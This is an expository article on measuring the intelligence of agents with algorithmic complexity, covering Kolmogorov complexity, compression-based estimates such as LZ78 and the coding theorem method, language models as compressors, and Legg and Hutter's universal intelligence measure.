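# Measuring the intelligence of agents within their environments by algorithmic complexity and lossless compression

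## Agents, environments and algorithmic complexity

Algorithmic complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs given data and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and many writers call it Kolmogorov complexity. Since the late 1990s, some computer scientists have tried to build measures of intelligence on it. Their proposals differ a good deal, but all include an agent (roughly, anything that senses and acts), an environment for it to act in, and a score that depends in some way on program length.

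### Why existing tests do not carry over

Testers scale the raw results of a modern IQ test to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so a person's score is relative to other people's. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that such a scale suits machines badly, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average would move with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter want an absolute scale instead.

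The choice of test items is also a problem, because a task such as remembering a list of digits is informative about a child but not about a computer. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues discuss the C-test, an earlier attempt to generate test questions from complexity theory, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. The C-test asked for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people's results correlated highly with their IQ scores. Other researchers then showed that specialised machine-learning programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. The C-test was similar enough to those tests to have the same weakness, and its designers stopped regarding it as universal. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that the training data of today's AI systems are so vast that nobody can easily tell how far they overlap with the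 test.

Psychometricians call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it when test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, treats measurement invariance as necessary for comparing populations and reports that it fails between people and language models on a personality test.

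People who study animals have the same difficulty. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual test may underrate them. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists three preconditions for a fair comparison between species: every animal must be able to perceive the stimuli, handle the apparatus and care enough to take part. A monkey and a bee will rarely meet all three with the same apparatus. Animal tests are also hard to validate. A child's IQ score predicts later school results, but it is hard to find an equivalent measure of success for animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

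*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) argues that tests for any kind of subject should be based on computation, and in particular on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length. This approach is attractive because any system that takes in and gives out signals produces data, and those data have a shortest program that generates them, whether the system has eyes, antennae or a network cable. This doesn't establish that program length has much to do with intelligence, which needs a separate argument for each measure.

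### Agents outside and inside their environments

An agent is a system that receives observations and produces actions. The environment is whatever supplies the observations and responds to the actions. The record of their exchange, in order, is the history. In Legg and Hutter's version the environment moves first and also sends a reward, a number for how good the agent's current situation is, so that a history runs

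o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃a₃…

with o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions. The agent, which they write π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, μ, is a rule of the same sort for the next observation and reward. The internal workings are left open: π could be a program, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 is the best policy. If the coins are strongly biased, an agent that keeps count can detect the bias from its history and change its guess. Some later measures drop the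 reward, but all of them keep some form of exchange between a system and its surroundings. Any such exchange can be written as a binary string, to which algorithmic complexity applies.

The framework assumes that the agent and the environment are separate and interact only by exchanging inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game by receiving pixels and sending button presses. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain directly. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by considering every computable environment, is in the same position. No computer can run AIXI, but a computer could run any of the environments it considers, so AIXI could not exist inside one of them.

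Unlike Alexei, real agents are embedded, which means that they are part of their environment and that the environment's own dynamics carry out their computation. A robot, for example, is made of the same kind of matter as the room it moves about in, it is smaller than the room, and the room can break it.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life as its example. Life is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. With only these rules, people have built patterns that work as universal computers, so some pattern, probably an enormous one, can run any program, including an agent's.

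We can treat such a pattern as an agent by drawing a boundary around it. The cells just outside the boundary are its input, and their states are its observations. Its actions are the changes it makes to some of the cells near the boundary, and the cells inside are its memory. But whoever describes the system chooses the boundary. The same rule updates the cells on both sides, and a stray pattern that drifts across can overwrite the memory.

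The agent's limits follow from the grid. A patch of 10,000 cells can be in at most 2^10,000 states, which is 10,000 bits of memory for everything the agent knows, its own program included. It cannot react quickly to distant events either, because influence travels at most one cell per step: a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on the 24 cells around it. A larger patch has more memory, but the grid is always larger still. (Lewandowski and colleagues offer Life only as proof that environments of this kind exist. They do not suggest that anyone program an agent in it.)

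The difference affects how agents can be measured. A tester can unplug Alexei from one game and plug him into another, so it makes sense to ask how the same Alexei does across many games. A tester can't move a Life pattern into another environment this way, because the pattern consists of live and dead cells and would probably stop being an agent under a different rule.

### The shortest program for a string

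To define algorithmic complexity exactly, fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. This is the reference machine. Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

is the length of the shortest program that makes U output the string x and halt. Conditional complexity is the same thing with some help:

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

Here the program receives a second string y as input, and only the program's length counts. By the usual convention, programs must also be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell where a program ends without a separate end marker. This requirement simplifies the theory and makes programs only slightly longer.

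Consider three strings of a million binary digits each.

The first string is a million zeros. Its complexity is tiny because a program can print 0 in a loop, and the only part of that program that depends on the string's length is the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write.

The second string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program that contains the whole string and prints it is a million bits long, plus a small overhead. A much shorter program almost certainly doesn't exist, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that short. With k = 20, the chance that some program saves more than 20 bits on a million coin flips is below one in a million.

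The third string is the first million binary digits of π. To the eye, and to most statistical tests, it looks like the second. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines Alice sending Bob the first ten billion decimal digits. If she designs her code from the frequencies of the digits she saves next to nothing, since all ten seem equally common and so do all the blocks of three. What she can do is send a formula, for instance

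π = 4 (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

together with the number of digits she wants, and let Bob's computer do the work. So the complexity of the π string is close to that of the zeros: a fixed program plus about 20 bits for the length.

That series converges so slowly that a million correct binary digits would take roughly 2^1,000,000 terms. Faster formulas exist and need only a slightly longer program, but K does not include running time, which is strange for a tool used to judge agents that have to act in time. The coin flips have nearly the highest complexity possible for a string of their length, so a measure that simply rewarded complex behaviour would rank random noise highest, even though nobody thinks a coin is intelligent.

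Conditional complexity, K(x|y), shows whether a complex string x can be predicted from another string y. Let y be the million coin flips and let x be the same sequence with every 0 and 1 swapped. x is as complex as y, so K(x) is about a million bits. Given y, a very short program can produce x by flipping each bit, so K(x|y) is perhaps a few dozen bits. If x came from a second, independent run of tosses, y would almost certainly be useless and K(x|y) would stay near a million. The difference between K(x) and K(x|y) is the amount of information that y contains about x.

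### How much the reference machine matters

All of this depends on U. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and if K changed freely with the choice of machine it would be useless as an absolute scale. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two suitable reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a short proof. Suppose U runs LISP and V runs Java. A single LISP program can translate and run any Java program. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program that outputs x. The LISP complexity of x is therefore at most its Java complexity plus the length of the translator. The same argument with a translator in the other direction gives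 the reverse bound.

Not every universal machine is suitable. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes one that does useful work only if the programmer types every program twice in a row. It can still compute anything that other machines can, but every complexity doubles, so the difference from an ordinary machine grows with the string and no constant bounds it. The theorem holds for machines that can simulate any other by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, and ordinary programming languages meet that condition.

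According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If c is 500 bits, the uncertainty is 0.05% for the million coin flips, but for a 20-bit string it is 25 times the length of the string, and the theorem has no practical force. The choice of machine can make this worse. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any given string has minimal complexity on some machine, since the string can be built into the machine. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard a bare statement that some string has complexity b as "not very meaningful". The theory instead supports statements about how complexity grows as strings get longer.

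Researchers still disagree about how well the complexity of short strings can be estimated. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) proposes estimating it from how often very small machines print each string, but acknowledges that the constant can greatly affect the results for strings this short. Vitányi objects that the estimates in this line of work are below about 20 bits, while the constant in the theorem behind the method is probably far above 100. His objection seems right insofar as the estimates are meant as values of K, but they may still be useful for ranking strings relative to one stated family of machines.

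An agent's history in a short test may be a few dozen symbols long, and the simplest environments have the shortest descriptions. Both are short enough that the choice of machine can decide the result of an intelligence measure.

### Why no program computes K

Suppose a program could take any string and return its complexity. A second program could use it to compute the complexity of every string in order, shortest first, then print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits and stop. Such a string must exist, since only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer.

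The second program consists of the supposed complexity calculator, a loop, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 40 bits in a self-delimiting code. If the calculator and the loop take 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,040 bits long. But it prints a string that, by construction, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The same contradiction arises for a calculator of any size, because the program grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so a high enough threshold will exceed the program's length. Therefore no such calculator can exist. The argument is related to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to describe that number in under twenty words.

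Trying every program in order of length and waiting for one to print x fails for a related reason. Some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all the programs up to a certain length for a thousand steps, then for a million, and so on, keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The length of that program can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell in general when it has. Vitányi shows that for any fixed number of steps and any margin of error, the estimate is off by more than the margin for infinitely many strings. No program can approach K from below.

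In practice, researchers use an upper bound on K that they can compute quickly, often the size of a compressed file. Anyone who bases a measure of intelligence on K must choose what to score, which could be the rewards an agent collects, the predictions it gets right, the complexity of its behaviour, or the information it still lacks. They must also specify which environment the score applies to and whether the agent is part of that environment or outside it. Finally, they must choose how to estimate K, since its exact value cannot be computed.

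## How lossless compression estimates algorithmic complexity

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a matching program, the decompressor, can rebuild the original exactly. Write C(x) for the compressed length of x in bits, and |D| for the length of the decompressor, written as a program for the reference machine. The decompressor with the compressed file attached is itself a program that prints x. Since K(x) is the length of the shortest program that does so,

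K(x) ≤ C(x) + |D|

give or take a few bits for joining the two parts. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes this sum as a rather straightforward way of approaching algorithmic complexity.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the program for a classical compressor such as gzip at a few kilobytes at most. That is negligible next to the size of a film, but a record of an agent's fifty left-or-right choices is only fifty bits long, so the decompressor is hundreds of times bigger than the data. Researchers mostly leave out the decompressor's length, |D|. This is harmless as long as they compare strings under one compressor, because |D| adds the same amount to each.

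The bound can show that a file's complexity is low, but not that it is high. If a million-bit file shrinks to 20,000 bits, its complexity is certainly low. If it doesn't shrink at all, it may be a record of coin tosses, or it may be the binary digits of π, which a very short program can print. In *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, which proposes a test of how a system's compressed output responds to its input, Zenil (2014) therefore calls compression a sufficient test of non-randomness.

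A program that took any x and returned a guaranteed maximum for the gap between C(x) + |D| and K(x) would also provide a lower bound on K(x), which is C(x) + |D| minus that maximum. The argument that no program can compute K(x) for every x applies to such lower bounds too, so a program that never errs can't guarantee a lower bound much greater than its own length for any string. For a billion coin flips, the highest lower bound that a 10,000-bit program could guarantee is about 10,000 bits.

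Vitányi describes a partial way around this. For any string of n bits, a program can compute a list of about n² candidates, at least one of which is a description of the string within a constant number of bits of the shortest. But no general method can identify which candidate that is.

Estimating K(x) with a compressor therefore requires an assumption about the data. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructs like π. If so, K(x) is not much smaller than the compressed length. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) argues that whether such an assumption holds depends on the source of the data. Standard compressors should give reasonable estimates if the source has only the computing power of a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, but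 not if it can compute a great deal or produces many pseudo-random patterns.

Lossless compression can greatly overestimate the algorithmic complexity of an agent's behavior when the agent is a computer, as many are. If a robot chooses its moves with a pseudo-random number generator, no standard compressor will shorten the record of those moves, even though a short program with the right starting number reproduces it exactly.

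### LZ78 step by step

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published the method now known as LZ78 in 1978, and many everyday compressors are related to it. LZ78 builds a dictionary of phrases as it reads a string from left to right. It reads until it has a phrase that is not yet in the dictionary, adds that phrase, and starts again at the next symbol. Every new phrase is then an old phrase plus one extra symbol, so the compressor can write it as a pair consisting of the old phrase's number (0 for the empty phrase) and the extra symbol.

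In the alternating string 0101010101010101, the first 0 is new, so it becomes phrase 1, and the 1 after it becomes phrase 2. The next 0 is already in the dictionary, so we read one more symbol and get 01, which becomes phrase 3. After that, 0 and 01 are both in the dictionary, so phrase 4 is 010. The table lists the remaining phrases, next to the irregular string 0010111001101000.

| Phrase | Alternating string | Pair | Irregular string | Pair |
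|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | 01 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 01 | (1, 1) | 011 | (2, 1) |
| 4 | 010 | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 5 | 10 | (2, 0) | 00 | (1, 0) |
| 6 | 101 | (5, 1) | 11 | (4, 1) |
| 7 | 0101 | (4, 1) | 010 | (2, 0) |
| 8 | – | – | 00 | (5), end of string |

The decompressor rebuilds the dictionary from the pairs, so the compressed file need not contain it.

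The alternating string gives 7 phrases and the irregular one gives 8, the last of which repeats an earlier phrase because the string ends before another symbol can be added. The pair for phrase k refers to one of the k − 1 earlier phrases or to the empty one, which takes log₂ k bits, rounded up. The extra symbol takes one more bit. The totals are 21 bits for the alternating string and 24 for the irregular one, so both encodings are longer than the original 16 bits, and they differ by three bits.

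The method needs long strings to work well. An alternating string contains only two different phrases of any given length, one starting with 0 and one with 1, so its phrases have to keep getting longer. Two hundred different phrases would take up at least 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 symbols, so an alternating string of 10,000 bits yields at most about 200. Ten thousand coin flips contain nearly every short phrase, so their phrases stay at around ten symbols each, and there are roughly 1,000 of them. By the same count as before, the alternating string now takes about 1,500 bits to encode, and the coin flips take about 10,000, roughly their original length.

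Even so, 1,500 bits is a poor estimate of K for the alternating string. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the description "n repetitions of 01" grows only by about log₂ n. For 5,000 repetitions, that is 13 bits on top of a fixed program. When the string is a million bits long, LZ78 needs about 22,000 bits. This is about 2% of the original length, down from 15%, but the bound is further from K in absolute terms.

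### Conditional complexity and shared information

Several measures of agents need conditional complexity, K(x|y), and compressors take only one file at a time. The way round is to glue the files together. One program that prints y and then x consists of the shortest program for y followed by the shortest program that turns y into x. It has length K(y) + K(x|y), and a theorem of the field shows that no program for the pair is shorter by more than a term that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length. Rearranging gives K(x|y) ≈ K(yx) − K(y), where yx is the file y with x appended. Putting compressed lengths in place of the complexities gives

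K(x|y) ≈ C(yx) − C(y)

The length of the decompressor cancels because it appears in both terms. *Clustering by Compression* (Cilibrasi and Vitanyi) defines conditional compressed information in this way, as the extra bits needed to compress the second file after the first.

For the information that y contains about x, K(x) − K(x|y), this gives

shared information ≈ C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)

if the order of the two files makes no difference to the compressor. Suppose x compresses to 30,000 bits, y to 40,000, and the two together to 45,000. Then x costs 5,000 bits given y, and they share 25,000.

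These estimates are less reliable than C(x) itself. C(x) errs in a known direction, but the difference between two upper bounds may be too high or too low. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi acknowledge that a better compressor could even make the result worse if it shortened some terms more than others, though they saw no noticeable sign of this in their experiments. Their theory also requires that, up to a small logarithmic term, two joined copies of a file compress to the same length as one, C(xx) = C(x), and that the order of two joined files does not affect their compressed length. They add two further conditions of the same kind. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) questions whether C(xy) − C(x) measures the information needed to describe y given x. That interpretation assumes that the compressor processes x first and then y, but nothing in the joined file marks where x ends.

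The first of these conditions fails badly when a compressor can refer back only a fixed distance, called its window. gzip's window is 32 kilobytes. If a 40-kilobyte file of random data is followed by an exact copy, each byte of the copy is 40 kilobytes away from the byte it matches. gzip can't refer back that far, so the compressed copy takes up as much space as the compressed original. The formula then estimates the complexity of the file given itself as 40 kilobytes, when the true value is a few bits.

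Window length also affects how well ordinary text compresses. Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia, first as one stream and then in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. The compressed size rose from 32.3% of the original to 48.1% with gzip, and from 23.0% to 50.0% with LZMA2, which has practically no limit on how far back it can refer. LZMA2 therefore did better than gzip on the single stream but slightly worse on the pieces. Similarly, when an agent repeats an old routine after a gap longer than the window, a compressor can encode the routine as if it were new.

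*Information Distance* (2012) gives a quick check for such problems: measure a file's distance from itself, on a scale where 0 means identical and about 1 means unrelated. For mitochondrial genomes, the compressor PPMZ correctly gave distances between 0.002 and 0.006, but gzip gave distances between 0.5 and 1. Gzip's window is probably not the whole explanation, because a genome of this sort has around 18,000 letters and would fit inside the window at one byte per letter.

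With a suitable compressor, the method has done well on real data. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to arrange 24 species into a family tree from their mitochondrial DNA, and the tree matched the accepted biology exactly. It also grouped Russian novels by author when given the original texts, but with English translations it partly grouped them by translator instead. The number of shared bits was presumably right in both cases, but that number doesn't show what the texts have in common.

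### What compressors miss

A Lempel-Ziv compressor fails more seriously on the million coin flips y and their bit-swapped copy x. K(x|y) is only a few dozen bits, but x shares no long stretch with y, so the compressor can't shorten x by referring back to y. It estimates the conditional complexity at about a million bits and the shared information at about zero, and both estimates are wrong by nearly the length of the string.

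Hector Zenil, who has worked on alternatives for many years, argues that this is a fault of the entire approach. In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), a reply to Vitányi's survey of the field, he writes that users of such compressors are "measuring basically Shannon entropy and counting repetitions in data". (Shannon entropy is the average number of bits per symbol that a code needs when it exploits only how often symbols, or blocks of symbols, occur.) By that standard the digits of π are random, and so is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5…, which follows an obvious rule but has no simple repetition. Zenil also objects to Vitányi's assumption about natural data, and says it is a huge leap from that assumption to the claim that K is close to the compressed length.

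*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2015) describes compressors as unsuitable for strings of less than a few hundred symbols, because the fixed parts of the compressed file take up more space than the data. Records of animal behaviour are often shorter than this, at only a few tens of symbols.

In experiments with ants, a scout found syrup in a maze of two-way forks and returned to its team, and researchers timed how long it spent passing on the route. There were 15 routes of two to six turns each, so the longest would fit into six bits. The Unix program Compress turned each route into a file of either 64 or 72 bytes. Bzip2 produced files of 37 to 39 bytes, and these sizes had no correlation with the scouts' times.

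### Counting the outputs of small programs

The alternative that Zenil and colleagues use is the coding theorem method. Imagine tossing a coin to write a program for a universal machine. A particular program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so the probability that a random program prints x is

m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

summed over all programs p that print x and halt. Short programs contribute most. A string with a short program is therefore likely to turn up, and Leonid Levin's coding theorem makes the connection exact up to a constant:

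K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1)

One can estimate a string's algorithmic complexity, K, by running many small programs and counting how often they print that string. If one output in 256 is the string x, the estimated complexity of x is 8 bits.

Zenil and colleagues take their counts from about 2.8 trillion Turing machines, which are simple model computers that read and write one symbol at a time. Each machine has five internal states and two symbols and starts on a blank tape. Because some machines never stop, the researchers need a time limit. Mathematicians have worked out the longest possible running time for the smallest machines. For larger ones, the researchers set the limit by educated guess and discard any machine that is still running.

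For the 15 ant routes, the method gives values from 3 to 8 bits, which correlate with the scouts' times at 0.82, compared with 0.61 for Compress. The sample is small, and some of the correlation must come from length, since longer routes tend to have higher values. Among the seven routes with six turns, the method identifies the simplest but does little to order the rest. Routes 000000 and 111111 have the lowest value (5 bits) and the shortest times (about 90 seconds). But the slowest route, 001000, has a value of 7 bits and a time of 220 seconds, while 101010 has a value of 8 bits and a time of 130 seconds.

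For strings too long to appear among the outputs, Zenil's group uses the block decomposition method. It cuts the string into short blocks, looks up each different block in the table of counts, and adds the values, plus log₂ n for a block that occurs n times:

BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ)

where CTM is the value from the table. Cut 10,000 alternating bits into blocks of ten and all 1,000 blocks are the same. The total is the table value of 0101010101 plus about 10 bits, far below LZ78's 1,500.

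However, the result depends on where the sequence is cut. A pattern that repeats every seven bits produces seven different ten-bit blocks, so the sum contains seven table values instead of one. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, including Zenil, *Nature Communications*, 2026) acknowledges that different block sizes can rank the same sequences differently, that the method may miss patterns that cross a block boundary, and that it behaves like entropy over long distances.

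This last admission weakens the case based on π. A ten-bit piece of π is indistinguishable from the same ten bits produced by coin tosses, and the program that generates all the digits is much too big to be among the machines in the table. Zenil reports that the block method gives π less than the maximum value, with a downward trend. That is a better result than entropy gives, but it is far from finding the formula.

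Vitányi's objection that the unknown constant in the coding theorem probably exceeds all the values in the table also still stands. Zenil concedes that his method does not prove that the constant is under control, that the reference machine is suitable, or even that the resulting rankings are stable. He offers evidence that the rankings are usually stable, since different families of small machines produce similar ones for the most frequent strings. He also points out that compressors add a constant too, through headers and instructions, as the ant routes show. His method seems better than compression for ranking short strings, but neither is much use for estimating K in bits at that length.

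*SuperARC* uses the method to test AI models for recursive compression, which it defines as discovering a rule that generates the data. Language models received 100 short binary sequences and had to give a formula for each. A correct formula scores up to 1 if it captures some rule, up to 0.1 if it only lists the positions of the 1s, and up to 0.01 if it prints the sequence outright. The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042, and all its answers were lists of positions. Fifteen models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because every answer was wrong. The results table gives the coding theorem and block decomposition methods a perfect score of 1.

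Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not obtain that perfect score by experiment. They write that the method "would achieve" it and that it excels "by design", which is unsurprising because the same method also measures the complexity of all the answers. The penalty for printing is also odd. If a short sequence has no rule behind it, a print statement is about the shortest program that produces it, and is therefore the right answer by the definition of K. A model could have avoided a zero by repeating the sequence it had just received, so the fifteen zeros probably reflect the deliberately bare prompt, or the way the testers processed the replies, at least as much as a lack of ability.

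### Prediction as compression

Any system that predicts can also compress by using arithmetic coding, which Delétang and colleagues illustrate with the word AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. The letters X and I narrow it further. The compressed message is a binary fraction that identifies the final interval, in this case the seven bits 0101010. A decoder with the same model makes the same divisions and recovers each letter by checking which part contains the fraction.

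Identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, and the final width is the product of all the probabilities. So each symbol costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. A symbol predicted at 50% costs one bit, one predicted at 99% costs about 0.015, and one that the model thought only 1% likely costs 6.6. The total for a sequence, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) writes it, is

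Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

with a bit or two of rounding for the whole message. Developers train language models to minimise this same quantity, under the name of cross-entropy loss. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that one can therefore work out a model's compression from its loss, without building the encoder.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If appending a 1 to a file makes the compressed version one bit longer, the compressor has in effect given that 1 a probability of a half. Measures of intelligence that count correct predictions therefore have much in common with those that count bits.

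### Counting the model

Language models compress well by this measure. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a network with seven billion parameters, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, while gzip compressed them to 32.3%. Llama 2 also compressed speech recordings more than FLAC, a format designed for audio, although its developers had trained it mainly on text.

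But the decoder needs the same network to reproduce the divisions of the interval, so the bound on K has to include the network's description, just as it includes gzip's few kilobytes. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 billion bytes, which brings the total to 1,408.9% of the original. That is useless as an upper bound on K, since a program that contains the text and prints it needs only 100%. If the compression rates stayed the same, Llama 2's total would become smaller than gzip's at around 60 billion bytes of text, far more than the record of most agents in most tests.

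Delétang and colleagues trained a small network, with 3.2 million parameters, on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.0% of its size, or 17.7% counting its parameters, a tighter bound than any of the standard compressors gave. On image data, however, the same network's output was more than twice the size of the input.

Many evaluations don't count the model's parameters in the code length. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks language models by how well they compress text, states that it excludes them, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, they should count. Without the parameters, the code length bounds K(x | network), the complexity of the text given the model, rather than K(x). Agentic code length, the number of bits that a system with tools still needs, also gives the decoder other things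 without counting their length.

The sender can also transmit the training program instead of the trained network. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme in which the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a first batch of text with the untrained network, which takes many bits. The receiver decodes it, both sides train on the batch in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly improved network. The sender never has to transmit the parameters, because the receiver computes them. The total length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses over training, so a network that learns quickly gives a smaller upper bound on the text's complexity than one that ends up equally good but learns slowly. However, decoding takes as long as training did.

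Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, use code length to solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They train a new network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle separately, trying to find the shortest program that prints the puzzle's grids, with any content allowed in the missing one. They expect the shortest program to tend to fill in the missing grid correctly, and the program they found did so for 20% of the evaluation puzzles. They minimise only the parts of the program that vary in length and treat the rest as a constant, including the space for the 76,000 parameters, which would take up far more room than the puzzle. Leaving out this constant doesn't affect which solution comes out shortest, but it matters a great deal when estimating the puzzle's complexity.

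## Universal intelligence: reward across all computable environments

Informally, Legg and Hutter call an agent intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different kinds of environment. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The measure uses algorithmic complexity only to set these weights, not to describe the agent's behaviour, which can be as regular or as random as you like provided it earns reward.

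### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over a set E of environments, K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there.

The set E contains the environments whose rules a computer can calculate. These rules may involve chance, since a program can calculate that heads has probability one half even though it can't predict a series of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because a computer couldn't run a test in one, and because most of them would have little structure to learn.

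K applies to strings, so each environment first needs a number, which it gets from a program that lists all the environments. K(μ) is the complexity of that number, roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 30 bits about one billionth, so a perfect result in the second adds about a millionth as much to the score as a perfect result in the first.

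The reward term needs a limit, because an agent that earns something in every round forever would have an infinite total. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round. Another averages 0.2 per round while it explores for 80 rounds, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

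The usual solution is to discount future rewards, for instance by multiplying a reward k rounds ahead by 0.95^k. An agent scored this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever horizon the discount sets, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. One of their examples gives a reward of 2^−k in round k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. These rewards shrink fast enough that their sum can't exceed 1, and how much the later rounds matter is part of the environment's definition.

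The environments must be weighted unequally, because giving infinitely many of them the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the same preference for simplicity.

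They illustrate the difference between intelligence and luck with a game. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", and the player receives the note for each yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will certainly say yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. E contains both this game and one in which yes always pays. The second game has a shorter description and therefore more weight, so the intelligent player does better on average.

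Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment may have a long description because it sends the agent an intricate stream of observations, yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing.

### How simple agents compare

Legg and Hutter cannot calculate Υ for any agent, because K is uncomputable and the sum is infinite, but they can argue that some agents score higher than others. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others, including trivial ones.

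A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the best rewards after each observation should beat both. It still fails in the environment that rewards alternation, because it doesn't remember its last action. A learner with a longer memory succeeds there but may fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k earns 2^−(k+4), while climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns about five times as much as two rounds of rest. To climb, an agent has to look two rounds ahead. AIXI has the highest possible Υ by construction. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that human brains may be so specialised for human senses that some learning algorithms would outscore them.

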